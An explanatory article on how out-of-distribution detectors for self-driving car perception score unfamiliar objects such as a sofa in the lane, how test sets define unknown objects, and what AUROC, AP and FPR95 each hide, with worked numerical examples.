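# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors for self-driving cars

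## What does an out-of-distribution detector do in a self-driving car?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a part of a self-driving car's perception system that scores how much an image, a region of an image or a laser point differs from the perception model's training data. Cars need one because a neural network returns an answer for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the answer alone often doesn't show that it is wrong. Researchers test these detectors on road scenes with unfamiliar objects or conditions, measuring how much of the unfamiliar material they flag and how much ordinary road they flag by mistake.

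A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel of a camera image. Many research models train on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes with 19 classes, among them road, wall, person and car. If a sofa is in the lane ahead, such a model must still assign every sofa pixel one of the 19 classes, because it has no class for sofas or for "none of these". It may label some pixels car and others wall. The worst label would be road, because the software that plans the car's path would then treat that part of the sofa as drivable.

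Segmentation networks also tend to be overconfident, even on objects absent from their training data, as *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) points out. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier for pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists that labels a deer as a car with high confidence. Furniture is a plausible case too. The road scenes that Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded for testing detectors in *DriveOSS* include office, folding and wooden chairs.

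A detector leaves the 19 classes unchanged and adds a second output. Adding a sofa class instead would still leave out objects such as mattresses and ladders. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) also note in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* that extra classes require a lot of annotated data and may even lower performance.

That output is an anomaly score for each pixel, which is higher the more unusual the pixel is. Anything covered by the classes and conditions in the training data is in-distribution and should score low. Some papers score familiarity instead, so the sign of a formula needs checking before any comparison. The detector raises an alarm wherever the score exceeds a threshold, and neighbouring pixels above the threshold form a component, which represents one suspected object. Lowering the threshold flags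 more of the sofa, but also more shadows, manhole covers and other harmless oddities.

Designers choose where to set the threshold, and their methods vary. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use only in-distribution data, setting the threshold so that a large fraction of familiar inputs passes without an alarm. Yan, Bhanderi and their co-workers calibrate it on validation scenes that contain unknown objects, which requires examples of such objects before testing, and then keep it fixed for the test scenes.

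### New objects, new conditions and the design domain

The sofa is an example of semantic shift, in which an object belongs to a class absent from training. Appearance shift, which papers often call covariate shift, is a change in how known things look. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then runs at night. The images still show cars, but their brightness and contrast have changed. If $x$ is the image and $y$ is the label, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same.

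Papers differ slightly in how they use the term "semantic shift." *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves it for classes that were not in the training data. Hodge and colleagues also include changes in the definition of a label, where the correct label changes but the images don't.

The distinction between semantic and appearance shift determines which alarms are correct. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a car in a novel colour is not an anomaly, because it still fits the definition of a car. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, want a monitor that reacts to fog and changed lighting as well as to new objects, and they give the whole image a single score. A detector built for one of these tasks may do poorly at the other. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025)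 examined two segmentation methods whose uncertainty outputs target local anomalies. Both responded to small, coherent unknown objects but struggled with global changes such as different weather or a different sensor. The two kinds of shift can also occur together, as with a sofa in the snow.

The car's developers set a further boundary, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, light and speeds for which they designed the driving system. The ODD can differ from what the training data cover. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic sign detector. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may fail to learn that sign if only a few training images show it. The model may also miss a sign that the data cover well, because the developers tuned the training for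 the best overall score and not for that sign.

The sofa on a city street in daylight, like the rare European sign, is inside the ODD but outside the training data. The reverse is also possible, since a system's training set may include some night images even if its ODD covers only daytime driving. An OOD alarm is therefore evidence that the perception model is receiving input unlike its training data, which is not quite the same as evidence that the car has left its ODD.

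### Scores from the model's own output

The cheapest detectors reuse numbers that the segmentation model computes anyway. For each pixel, the last layer outputs one real number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest anomaly score is the negative of the largest probability, $-\max_k p_k$, known as the maximum softmax probability score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned against reading the probability as confidence, because the softmax's exponential turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its predicted class had a probability of 91%. They still argued for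 using the score because unfamiliar inputs tended to get lower probabilities than correctly classified familiar ones, and a detector only needs that ordering.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, noticed another weakness of softmax in models with hundreds of classes. When several classes look alike, softmax splits the probability among them. Suppose a delivery van gets equally high logits for car and truck. Its largest probability is then about one half, so the van looks out-of-distribution even though nothing about it is new. They instead use the negative of the largest logit, $-\max_k z_k$, without applying softmax, so a second high logit doesn't change the score.

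Liu and colleagues combine all the logits into a quantity they call energy:

$$E = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, a constant often set to 1. High energy indicates an unusual input. Ordinary classifier training lowers the energy of the training data, so inputs unlike that data should tend to have higher energy.

A made-up example with three classes (road, car and building) instead of the 19 shows how these scores differ. A pixel on the sofa has logits 1, 3 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72, 20.09 and 1, which add up to 23.80.

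- Softmax gives probabilities of 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04, so the maximum softmax score is −0.84. The label is car.
- The maximum logit score is −3.
- The energy, with $T = 1$, is −log 23.80, or −3.17.

A pixel on a real car might have logits of 7, 9 and 6, each 6 higher than the sofa pixel's. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities are identical and the maximum softmax score is again −0.84. No threshold on that score can separate the sofa from the car. The maximum logit score, however, is now −9 and the energy −9.17, and a threshold of −5 on either would flag the sofa and pass the car.

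These numbers were chosen to show the effect, but it has a general form. With $T = 1$, Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the largest probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. For the sofa pixel that is −3.17 + 3, and for the car pixel −9.17 + 9, so both come to −0.17. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two terms partly cancel, and the largest probability loses information that could have distinguished the pixels. In their example with real images, a classifier of small photographs gave a largest probability of 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for an out-of-distribution image from a different dataset, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

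According to *TriScore* (2026), some classes receive systematically larger logits even on in-distribution data, so a raw energy score mixes this class bias with evidence about the particular input. *TriScore* proposes subtracting each class's average logit, estimated on in-distribution data, before computing the energy score.

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk divide it by its largest possible value, so that with $q$ classes the score runs from 0 to 1:

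$$H = -\frac{1}{\log q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is 1 when all classes are equally probable and approaches 0 as one class's probability approaches 1. The made-up sofa pixel and the car pixel both have an entropy of 0.48, because entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities, which are the same for both. Neither pixel would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.7, which the three researchers use in one illustration. The researchers also retrain the model so that unfamiliar objects produce higher entropy.

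### Training with example outliers

For the retraining they took photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and dropped every image with an object that Cityscapes also contains. That left 46,751 images. In each pass through the training data they mixed 297 of these into the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. The model then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{in} + \lambda\,\ell_{out}, \qquad \ell_{out} = -\frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \log p_k$$

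The term $\ell_{in}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels on street scenes. The term $\ell_{out}$ applies to the COCO images and is smallest when all classes are equally probable, which is also when entropy is highest. The value of $\lambda$ is 0.9. The hope is that the model generalises, so that a sofa produces high entropy because many other odd objects did during training.

It is debatable whether the test objects still count as unknown after this retraining. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) object in *Far Away in the Deep Space* that training on outliers means out-of-distribution data can no longer be interpreted as completely unknown. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk can reply that no object in their test data appeared in the retraining, though they acknowledge some resemblance, since the test data include dogs and the COCO images include cats. The objection seems right about the word "unknown",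 but the method can still be useful because a car's developers are free to train on any odd objects they can find.

### Scores from features, regions and reconstructions

The logits are only the last step of the computation. Before them, the network represents each patch of the image as a long vector of numbers, its features, and a detector can measure how far those features lie from the ones that the training data produced. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The anomaly score of an input with features $f$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

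$$d = \min_c \,(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix rescales the distance, so a deviation counts for less in directions where familiar features vary a lot anyway.

Lee and colleagues worked with images that each belong to one class. Street scenes are messier, because every patch needs its own verdict and a class such as building covers very different surfaces. Galesso and colleagues therefore do without class means. They keep a library of 100,000 feature vectors from the training set, find the $k$ entries closest to the patch under test (usually three) and use the average distance:

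$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert f - r_i \rVert$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are those neighbours. Keser and colleagues apply the same general idea to whole images. One of their simpler variants compares the features of a new image with the mean features of the training images, by the angle between the two vectors.

Object boundaries cause trouble for several of these scores. Where a car meets the road, the model has moderate support for both classes and strong support for neither, and a score based on the largest logit mistakes that for novelty. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, short for "rejected by all", address this with a kind of segmentation model that proposes regions and classifies each region as a unit. The model's support for class $k$ at a pixel, $L_k$, is a sum over the proposed regions: the region's probability for class $k$ times the pixel's degree of membership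 in the region. They found that most of the components that propose regions specialise in one class and behave almost like separate yes-or-no classifiers. A pixel that none of them accepts is an outlier, which gives the score

$$\text{RbA} = -\sum_{k} \tanh(L_k)$$

where the tanh function squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a pixel in the middle of a car has support 1 for car, a pixel on the car's edge has 0.5 for car and 0.5 for road, and a sofa pixel has almost none for anything. The maximum logit scores are −1, −0.5 and about 0, so the edge looks half as strange as the sofa. The RbA scores are −0.76, −0.92 and about 0, and the edge no longer stands out.

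Nayal and colleagues also offer a version with outlier training. They paste COCO objects into Cityscapes images and adjust only 0.21% of the model's parameters, to preserve its performance on the known classes.

*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) takes a different approach, based on reconstruction. A generative network takes the segmentation model's label map and generates a street scene to match it. If the model labelled the sofa as road, the network generates road there, and the generated image differs from the camera image at that spot.

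The repainted image differs from the original in harmless ways everywhere, because a label map records that a car is present but not that it is red. Subtracting one image from the other would show all these differences, so Lis and colleagues train a second network to pick out the ones that matter. To make its training examples of mislabelled objects without needing any unknown objects, they take correct label maps, swap the labels of randomly chosen objects for wrong ones and repaint the scene.

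Some recent detectors combine several kinds of evidence. The detector in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) outlines the road as a polygon, looks for gaps in it that the segmentation does not account for, and checks each gap with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) also uses a vision-language model to reduce false alarms. Yan and colleagues still use the older formulas (maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, entropy, energy and RbA) in their 2026 benchmark, but apply them to the points of a laser scanner instead of the pixels of a camera.

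When the detector raises an alarm, the car may switch to a cautious fallback, such as slowing down, or pass the decision to a human. Developers may also use the flagged data to update the model later. Whether any of this makes the car safer depends on much more than the detector.

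## What should count as an unknown object in a test?

Before anyone can score a detector, someone has to decide which parts of each test image deserve an alarm. Researchers have used four different targets:

- an object of a class that the perception model did not train on
- any obstacle on the road, whether or not the model knows its class
- a scene that looks unfamiliar, whatever objects it contains
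- any input on which the perception model makes an error

Under all four targets, a detector should usually raise an alarm for a sofa in the lane, but the targets differ on more ordinary cases. The table shows when a detector should raise an alarm under each target if the perception model was trained on Cityscapes, which has only daytime images.

| Case | Untrained class | Road obstacle | Unfamiliar scene | Model error |
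|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickshaw in the lane | Disputed | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, if no class fits it |
| Child in the lane | No | Yes | No | Only if mislabelled |
| Car ahead at night | No | Yes | Yes | Only if mislabelled |
| Pothole | Probably not | Depends on its depth | Perhaps | Only if not labelled road |

Whether a rickshaw counts as unknown is disputed because the list of classes doesn't settle it. Chan and colleagues give cars, vans and rickshaws as an example of a fuzzy boundary between classes, yet their own test lists rickshaws as unknown vehicles, along with jet skis and carriages. The answer also depends on the training set. *IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of Indian road scenes, has separate classes for auto-rickshaws, animals and billboards. A detector should therefore flag a rickshaw if its model was trained on Cityscapes, but not if it was trained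 on IDD. IDD also has a "vehicle fallback" label for ambiguous vehicles, which makes it hard to say which vehicles would be unknown to a model trained on it.

Objects near a class boundary also seem harder to detect. Chan and colleagues tested the entropy-based detector of Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk and reported its results by object type. On a 0-to-100 scale that counts whole objects instead of pixels, the detector scored 41.9 on images with only animals, 25.4 on images with other anomalies such as tents and cones, and 16.2 on images with only vehicles.

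Potholes are a difficult case for every target. A pothole is a hole in a surface labelled as road in Cityscapes, so "road" is arguably the correct label. Judging the detector by the model's errors doesn't help, because if both the annotators and the model label the pothole as road, the model has made no error, even if the hole is deep enough to break a wheel.

### Untrained objects and road obstacles

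*SegmentMeIfYouCan* has two tasks with separate images and labels. For the anomaly task, annotators labelled anything that fits one of the 19 Cityscapes classes as "not anomaly" and anything that clearly fits none of them as "anomaly". They assigned ambiguous cases, and things of little interest in a street scene such as mountains, water and street lights, to an ignored region, often called void. An alarm inside an ignored region does not count as a false alarm.

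In the obstacle task, the annotators marked every object surrounded by drivable area, whatever its class, and ignored everything outside the road. Patches of road that look odd count as drivable. Chan and colleagues added this task partly because of the fuzzy boundaries and partly because Cityscapes has void regions. Those regions appear in the training images, but a network learns no label for them, so they are neither known nor strictly new.

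A child on the road counts as an obstacle under this rule, but Chan and colleagues chose only obstacles that are also anomalies, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Their obstacle images therefore can't show whether a detector would flag a child, and a detector loses no points on them for responding only to classes it wasn't trained on.

The two tasks can still rank detectors differently. One method in the 2021 results, embedding density, scores how rare a pixel's features are compared with the Cityscapes training data. Average precision (AP) is higher the more consistently a detector scores unknown pixels above known ones. Embedding density had an AP of 37.5% on the anomaly task, compared with 28.0% for the maximum softmax score, but only 0.8% on the obstacle task, compared with 15.7%. Chan and colleagues attribute the poor result to the variety of road surfaces in the obstacle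 images. Such a detector flags gravel or wet asphalt as unfamiliar, which would be correct if the task were to find anything that looks unfamiliar, but is a false alarm when the task is to find obstacles.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "anomaly" and "obstacle." *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, uses "obstacle" only for objects present in the training data, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for both known and unknown objects.

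### What ignored regions leave out

Leaving part of an image out of the scoring can hide most of a detector's false alarms, as de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*. They tested a detector on LostAndFound, a dataset of small objects on German streets. When they scored only the road region, AP was 87.46%, and a threshold that caught 95% of the obstacle pixels also flagged 1.81% of the known ones. When they scored the full image, AP fell to 0.20% and the false positive rate rose to 70.49%. Obstacles fill about 0.12% of the pixels in these images, so random scores would give an AP of about 0.12%.

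The full-image figures probably make the detectors look somewhat worse than they are. De Martino and colleagues treat LostAndFound as completely labelled, but according to Chan and colleagues it has labels only for the road surface and the objects on it. With no regions ignored, everything off the road counts as known, so flagging a roadside bench counts as a false alarm even though Cityscapes has no class for benches. Still, benches and similar objects can't fill 70% of a street scene, so most of these false alarms must be real errors. Whether they would matter in a car depends on whether the planning software can discard alarms away from the road, which requires locating the road.

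In their October 2026 dataset, DriveOSS, Yan and colleagues count an object outside the 19 training classes as an unknown only if it is on the drivable surface or immediately beside it. That surface includes roads, parking areas, lane markings and the kerb. Permanent fixtures farther away, such as benches, bus shelters and bins on the far sidewalk, go into a separate class that is not scored.

This rule combines the first two targets because the object must be in the way and the model must not have been trained on it. Annotators can apply the rule consistently, and it focuses on things a car might hit. But a bin next to the road counts as an unknown while the same bin on the far sidewalk is not scored, although it is equally unfamiliar to the model in both places. The rule also depends on the drivable surface having a clear edge. Varma and colleagues describe Indian roads where the muddy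 sides are drivable to some extent and dirt obscures the boundary, so annotators there would often have to guess.

In *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) count an object as unknown if it falls outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, is in the driving area or able to move there, and is large or heavy enough for a collision to affect the car. Objects that meet only the first condition, such as roadside billboards and small twigs, go into the ignored region.

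These two rules would classify some objects differently. A deer at the edge of a wood counts as unknown under Xia and colleagues' rule because it can walk onto the road, but not under Yan and colleagues' rule, because it is not yet beside the drivable surface. Foam blocks are on Yan and colleagues' list of unknowns, but many would be too light to count under Xia and colleagues' rule. Weight is also hard to judge from a photograph, because an empty cardboard box looks much like a full one.

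### Known objects labelled as unknown

Some test sets have labels that conflict with their own definition of an unknown object, or with the definition that later users apply. LostAndFound marks children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in the Cityscapes training set. If a detector gives a child a low anomaly score because the model was trained on images of people, the test counts the child as a missed anomaly. Chan and colleagues note that other people in the same images are not marked as anomalies.

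The labels suited the dataset's original purpose. In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera and colleagues (2016) wanted to find lost cargo and other small hazards with a stereo camera. The methods they compared used greyscale images and looked for shapes that rise from the road, so an object's height mattered but its class did not, and they left objects lower than 5 cm out of their results. The survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists humans among the dataset's object categories, along with "emotional hazards", meaning animals or toys. The labels became a problem only when other researchers used them to test for untrained classes.

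Chan and colleagues removed the images with known objects or invalid labels, which reduced the test set from 1,203 to 1,043 images. The older version still seems to be in use, since de Martino and colleagues report 1,203 test images.

BDD-Anomaly has a related problem. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues made it from BDD100K, a collection of American driving images, by setting aside all images with motorcycles, bicycles or trains and treating these three classes as the unknowns. This works for a model trained only on the remaining images, but Cityscapes includes all three classes, so they are not unknowns for a model trained on it. For this reason, Chan and colleagues chose not to use BDD-Anomaly. They also found mislabeled trains and bicycles in it.

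Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling every pixel, have their own standard test for unknowns. Researchers train the model on BDD100K or on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 labelled classes, then run it on selected photographs from two other collections, COCO and Open Images. They assume these photographs contain no objects from the known classes, so every box the model draws there counts as an error that a good OOD score should flag.

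Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that the assumption is false. Many of the photographs show people or parts of people. Others show dining tables, a Pascal VOC class, but the labels cover only the spoons, glasses and food on them. The test therefore counts correct detections of these tables as errors.

The same protocol leaves out any unknown object that the model does not detect, because an OOD score applies only to boxes the model has drawn. In one combination, a model trained on BDD100K drew no box in 59% of the supposedly unknown images, so these images had no effect on its result.

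Montoya and colleagues repaired the test by removing overlapping images, first automatically by label and then by hand. They sorted the unknowns for Pascal VOC into "near" ones, which resemble a known class, and "far" ones. A fox or a leopard is near for a model trained to detect dogs and cats, and a bed is near for one trained to detect couches. They call the sets for BDD100K "farther" because everyday photographs have little in common with driving scenes. The six new sets contain 7,767 images.

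They also counted how many of the labelled unknown objects the methods found, which was about 14% on the near sets and between 3% and 9% on the farther ones, depending on the type of method. Near unknowns were easier to locate, but the models mistook them for known objects more often. The older protocol's scores barely differed between near and far sets. Since the farther sets are not road scenes, the low figures don't predict how often a driving model would miss a sofa in the street, but they do show that a model can get a respectable test score even when it misses most of the unknown objects.

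Tests of image classifiers have similar faults. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that known classes appear in more than half the images of some widely used "unknown" sets. It also reports that test makers sometimes declare a class unknown but leave its images in the data used to teach the detector what is normal. The detector then learns to accept those images, and it can score unknown objects as more normal than known ones.

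Test sets still differ in difficulty after known objects are removed. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares test sets using one classifier and the best of 21 OOD detectors for each set. The error rate was 1.2% on photographs of plants and 18.8% on a set whose makers had taken care to exclude known classes. It was about 65% on the paper's own set, drawn from ImageNet's validation images.

### Should the target be the model's errors?

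Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that all this effort to define the unknown is misplaced. A monitor is there to stop a model's wrong answers before they cause harm, so a test should measure whether it catches wrong answers. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer for an input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ the true answer. The model's scope is then

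$$D_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

and a perfect monitor raises an alarm for every input outside the scope and for no other.

Guérin and colleagues argue, in part, that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. When they brightened test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. No step is clearly the point where the images become out-of-distribution. Even if everyone agreed on a boundary, a detector that followed it exactly could reject inputs that the model handles well and let through familiar inputs that it gets wrong. The model's errors are easy to count on labelled data, so they see no need to measure a substitute.

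The tests of this argument used classifiers of small photographs, not driving systems. The first test simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy because the experimenter knows which images came from outside the training distribution. When the outside images showed new classes, this detector caught every error on them, but in most cases it still missed more than 7% of all the model's errors because the model also misclassified some familiar images. It missed a larger share when the outside images were brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar ones. In a separate comparison of six real detectors, the ranking changed depending on whether the target was outside images or the model's errors.

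The 7% figure depends on how common new classes are in the test, and on the road a detector would probably miss a far larger share of errors. Suppose 10 of 10,000 objects belong to untrained classes, and the model mislabels all 10 of them and 1% of the rest, or about 100. A perfect detector of untrained classes would catch 10 of the 110 errors and miss the other 100, which is about 91%.

The same numbers also support keeping the class-based target. A monitor that caught all 100 ordinary errors and none of the 10 untrained objects would detect 91% of all errors. Someone who saw only that figure would not know that the monitor missed every untrained object. The effect would probably be stronger in segmentation, where a model makes many small errors along the edges of known objects.

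The error target also changes with every model. Retraining a network changes which inputs it gets wrong, so a test can't have a fixed list of correct alarms, and detectors attached to different networks have different tasks. Class labels stay valid as long as the training classes stay the same. Guérin and colleagues themselves consider new classes the better-defined kind of OOD input. An alarm for a new class also always flags an error.

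It seems best to keep the two measurements separate. For the child and the car at night, it is useful to know whether the model got them wrong, which is what the error target measures. For sofas and deer, the class-based target is more informative, because there are too few of them to show up in an overall error rate. Guérin and colleagues similarly suggest including OOD samples in tests of error detection.

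### Objects the model may have seen on the web

A class-based test treats an object without a label as new to the model. This assumption is doubtful for the many recent detectors that use networks pretrained on huge collections of web images. Yan and Elger check suspicious regions with CLIP, and de Martino and colleagues take their features from DINOv2. Both detectors work without example outliers from the researchers, but the web images used to pretrain CLIP and DINOv2 almost certainly included sofas, ladders and deer.

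Researchers disagree about whether to keep defining unknown objects by category. *OODBench* (2026) calls such definitions inadequate for vision-language models because the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data has become unclear. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) still counts every label outside the chosen list as unknown, even though its detectors are built on CLIP, a vision-language model.

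In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose defining the unknown separately for each model. They give the model an image and a short text naming what the image shows, then measure the model's similarity score for the pair. If the score exceeds a threshold, they count the concept as known to the model; otherwise, they count it as out-of-distribution. They set each model's threshold using 2,000 ordinary reference images, so that only about 5% of such images would match any of the test's concepts by accident.

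By this measure, models pretrained on web data fail to recognize many concepts. Across 37 models and about 550 concepts, recognition rates ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set of images and from 0.5% to 59.6% on a harder subset. Newer models were not reliably better. On the full set, models released in 2025 averaged 72.5%, compared with 74.6% for those released in 2024.

The harder subset needs some caution because Luo and colleagues selected images that one version of CLIP scored as dissimilar to their assigned concept. Their manual check removed unusable files but not web images that show something other than that concept, and a filter for low similarity would tend to keep those. Some of the failures may therefore be due to faults in the data. The concepts also come from many fields, not specifically from roads.

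Results on road scenes suggest that pretraining alone doesn't make unknown objects easy to find. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) tested a pretrained network on the 60 images of RoadAnomaly without further training and obtained an AP of 50.02%. The best detector in its comparison, which had further training, reached 95.21%. However, a nearest-neighbour method by Galesso and colleagues reached 85.60% without further training, so performance depends heavily on how a detector uses the features.

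The sofa is still unknown in a practical sense, because pretraining doesn't give the segmentation model a label for it. But a good result on sofas may not generalise as far. A detector may do well on them because its features already represent them, and it could do worse on an object that is rare on the web. Test makers could look for this by running Luo and colleagues' check on every test object and reporting separate detection rates for the objects that the pretrained network recognises and those it doesn't. The check would work for CLIP but not directly for DINOv2, which has no text input.

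## How are detection scores computed, and what does each one hide?

Annotators mark the unknown pixels, and papers on road scenes usually report how well a detector's anomaly scores match those labels using AUROC, average precision (AP) and FPR95. We can compute all three by hand for two invented detectors that score the same ten pixels.

| Pixel | Label | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
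| Sofa, seat | Unknown | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Sofa, back | Unknown | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Sofa, arm | Unknown | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Sofa, leg | Unknown | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Manhole cover | Known | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Shadow | Known | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Car | Known | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Wall | Known | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Road | Known | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Person | Known | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.65, detector A flags three of the four sofa pixels and nothing else, so its detection rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 0%. Its precision, the share of flagged pixels that are unknown, is 100%. Detector B flags the whole sofa and the manhole cover, so its detection rate is 100%, its false positive rate is 1 in 6, or 17%, and its precision is 4 in 5, or 80%. A different threshold would change these figures, so papers prefer scores that don't depend on the choice of threshold.

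AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unknown pixel scores higher than a random known one. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. Random scores would give an AUROC of 50%. Four unknown and six known pixels make 24 pairs. Detector A ranks 18 of them correctly, or 75%, because the sofa's leg scores below all six known pixels. Detector B ranks 20 correctly, or 83%, because each sofa pixel scores below only one known pixel, the manhole cover.

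To compute AP, go down the list from the highest score, note the precision each time an unknown pixel appears, and take the average. For detector A the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/3 and 4/10, which gives an AP of 85%. For detector B they are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which gives 68%. In general,

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $R_n$ and $P_n$ are the detection rate and the precision after flagging the $n$ highest-scoring pixels. Random scores give an AP close to the share of unknown pixels, which is 40% here.

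FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels. There are only four unknown pixels here, so the threshold has to catch all of them. Detector A flags the sofa's leg only after flagging every known pixel, so its FPR95 is 100%, while Detector B's is 17%. Random scores would give about 95% in a large test.

Detector A therefore has the better AP, and detector B has the better AUROC and FPR95. Which one is safer depends on whether the pixel that detector A misses is part of an object it has otherwise found, and none of the three scores measures this. The miss hardly matters if the pixel is the leg of a sofa, but if it were a separate brick, detector A would have missed a whole object with exactly the same scores.

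### Why rare unknowns lower the precision

Real road scenes contain a much larger share of known pixels than the table. Suppose each known pixel occurs 100 times with the same score. AUROC and FPR95 don't change, because both treat the known and unknown pixels as separate groups. Detector B's AP falls from 68% to 2.4%, since 100 manhole-cover pixels now rank above the sofa. Detector A's AP falls only from 85% to 75%. When unknowns are rare, AP depends mostly on which pixels rank highest.

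The effect on precision follows from a short formula. If a share $\pi$ of the pixels is unknown, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

A detector that catches 90% of the unknown pixels and wrongly flags 1% of the known ones has a precision of 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48%, when unknowns make up 1% of the pixels. Its precision falls to about 18% when they make up 0.25%, even though it tells the two groups apart equally well in both cases.

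Test sets differ by more than this. By Chan and colleagues' figures, unknown pixels make up about 14% of the scored area in the images for their anomaly task and 0.3% in those for their obstacle task. The same invented detector would have about 94% precision on the anomaly images and 22% on the obstacle images, so AP scores from the two sets can't be compared with each other.

In DriveOSS, LIDO, a detector that scores laser points by their features, had a slightly worse AUROC on the test scenes than on the validation scenes (91.70% versus 92.97%) and a slightly worse FPR95 (32.66% versus 30.13%), but a higher AP (4.44% versus 3.35%). This is probably because the test scenes contain more unknown points, about 308 per frame versus about 86 according to counts published by Yan and colleagues. With more unknown points, the same quality of ranking would produce a higher AP.

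AP is useful to someone who has to respond to alarms because it reflects precision, whereas AUROC can look excellent while nearly every alarm is false. But an AP means little unless it is reported with the share of unknowns, and a test set with a much higher share than real driving will make the alarms look more trustworthy than they would be on the road.

### When AP and FPR95 disagree

The invented detectors A and B have close counterparts in the 2026 results of Yan and colleagues. They combined several segmentation models for laser scans with the scoring formulas from earlier camera work, and also tested LIDO. These are some of the results on the DriveOSS test scenes, in percent:

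| Model and score | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask4Former3D, RbA | 67.91 | 100.00 | 12.57 |
| Mask4Former3D, maximum softmax | 79.43 | 98.74 | 10.27 |
| LCPS-lidar, entropy | 79.76 | 46.95 | 1.38 |
| P3Former, RbA | 89.80 | 45.94 | 3.53 |
| LIDO | 91.70 | 32.66 | 4.44 |

Mask4Former3D with the RbA score has the best AP of all the combinations tested, but its FPR95 is worse than random scores would give. It must rank some unknown points very high, or its AP would be lower. However, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the unknown points also flags every known point. Ties may be the cause. RbA squeezes its values with the tanh function, so many confidently labelled points, known and unknown, may share practically the same lowest score, and no threshold can separate them.

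AUROC can also hide large differences between detectors. Mask4Former3D with maximum softmax and LCPS-lidar with entropy have almost the same AUROC, yet one has seven times the AP and the other has half the FPR95. None of these detectors would be usable at the threshold needed to catch 95% of unknown points. At that threshold, LIDO, which looks like the most balanced choice, as Yan and colleagues say, flags a third of all known points.

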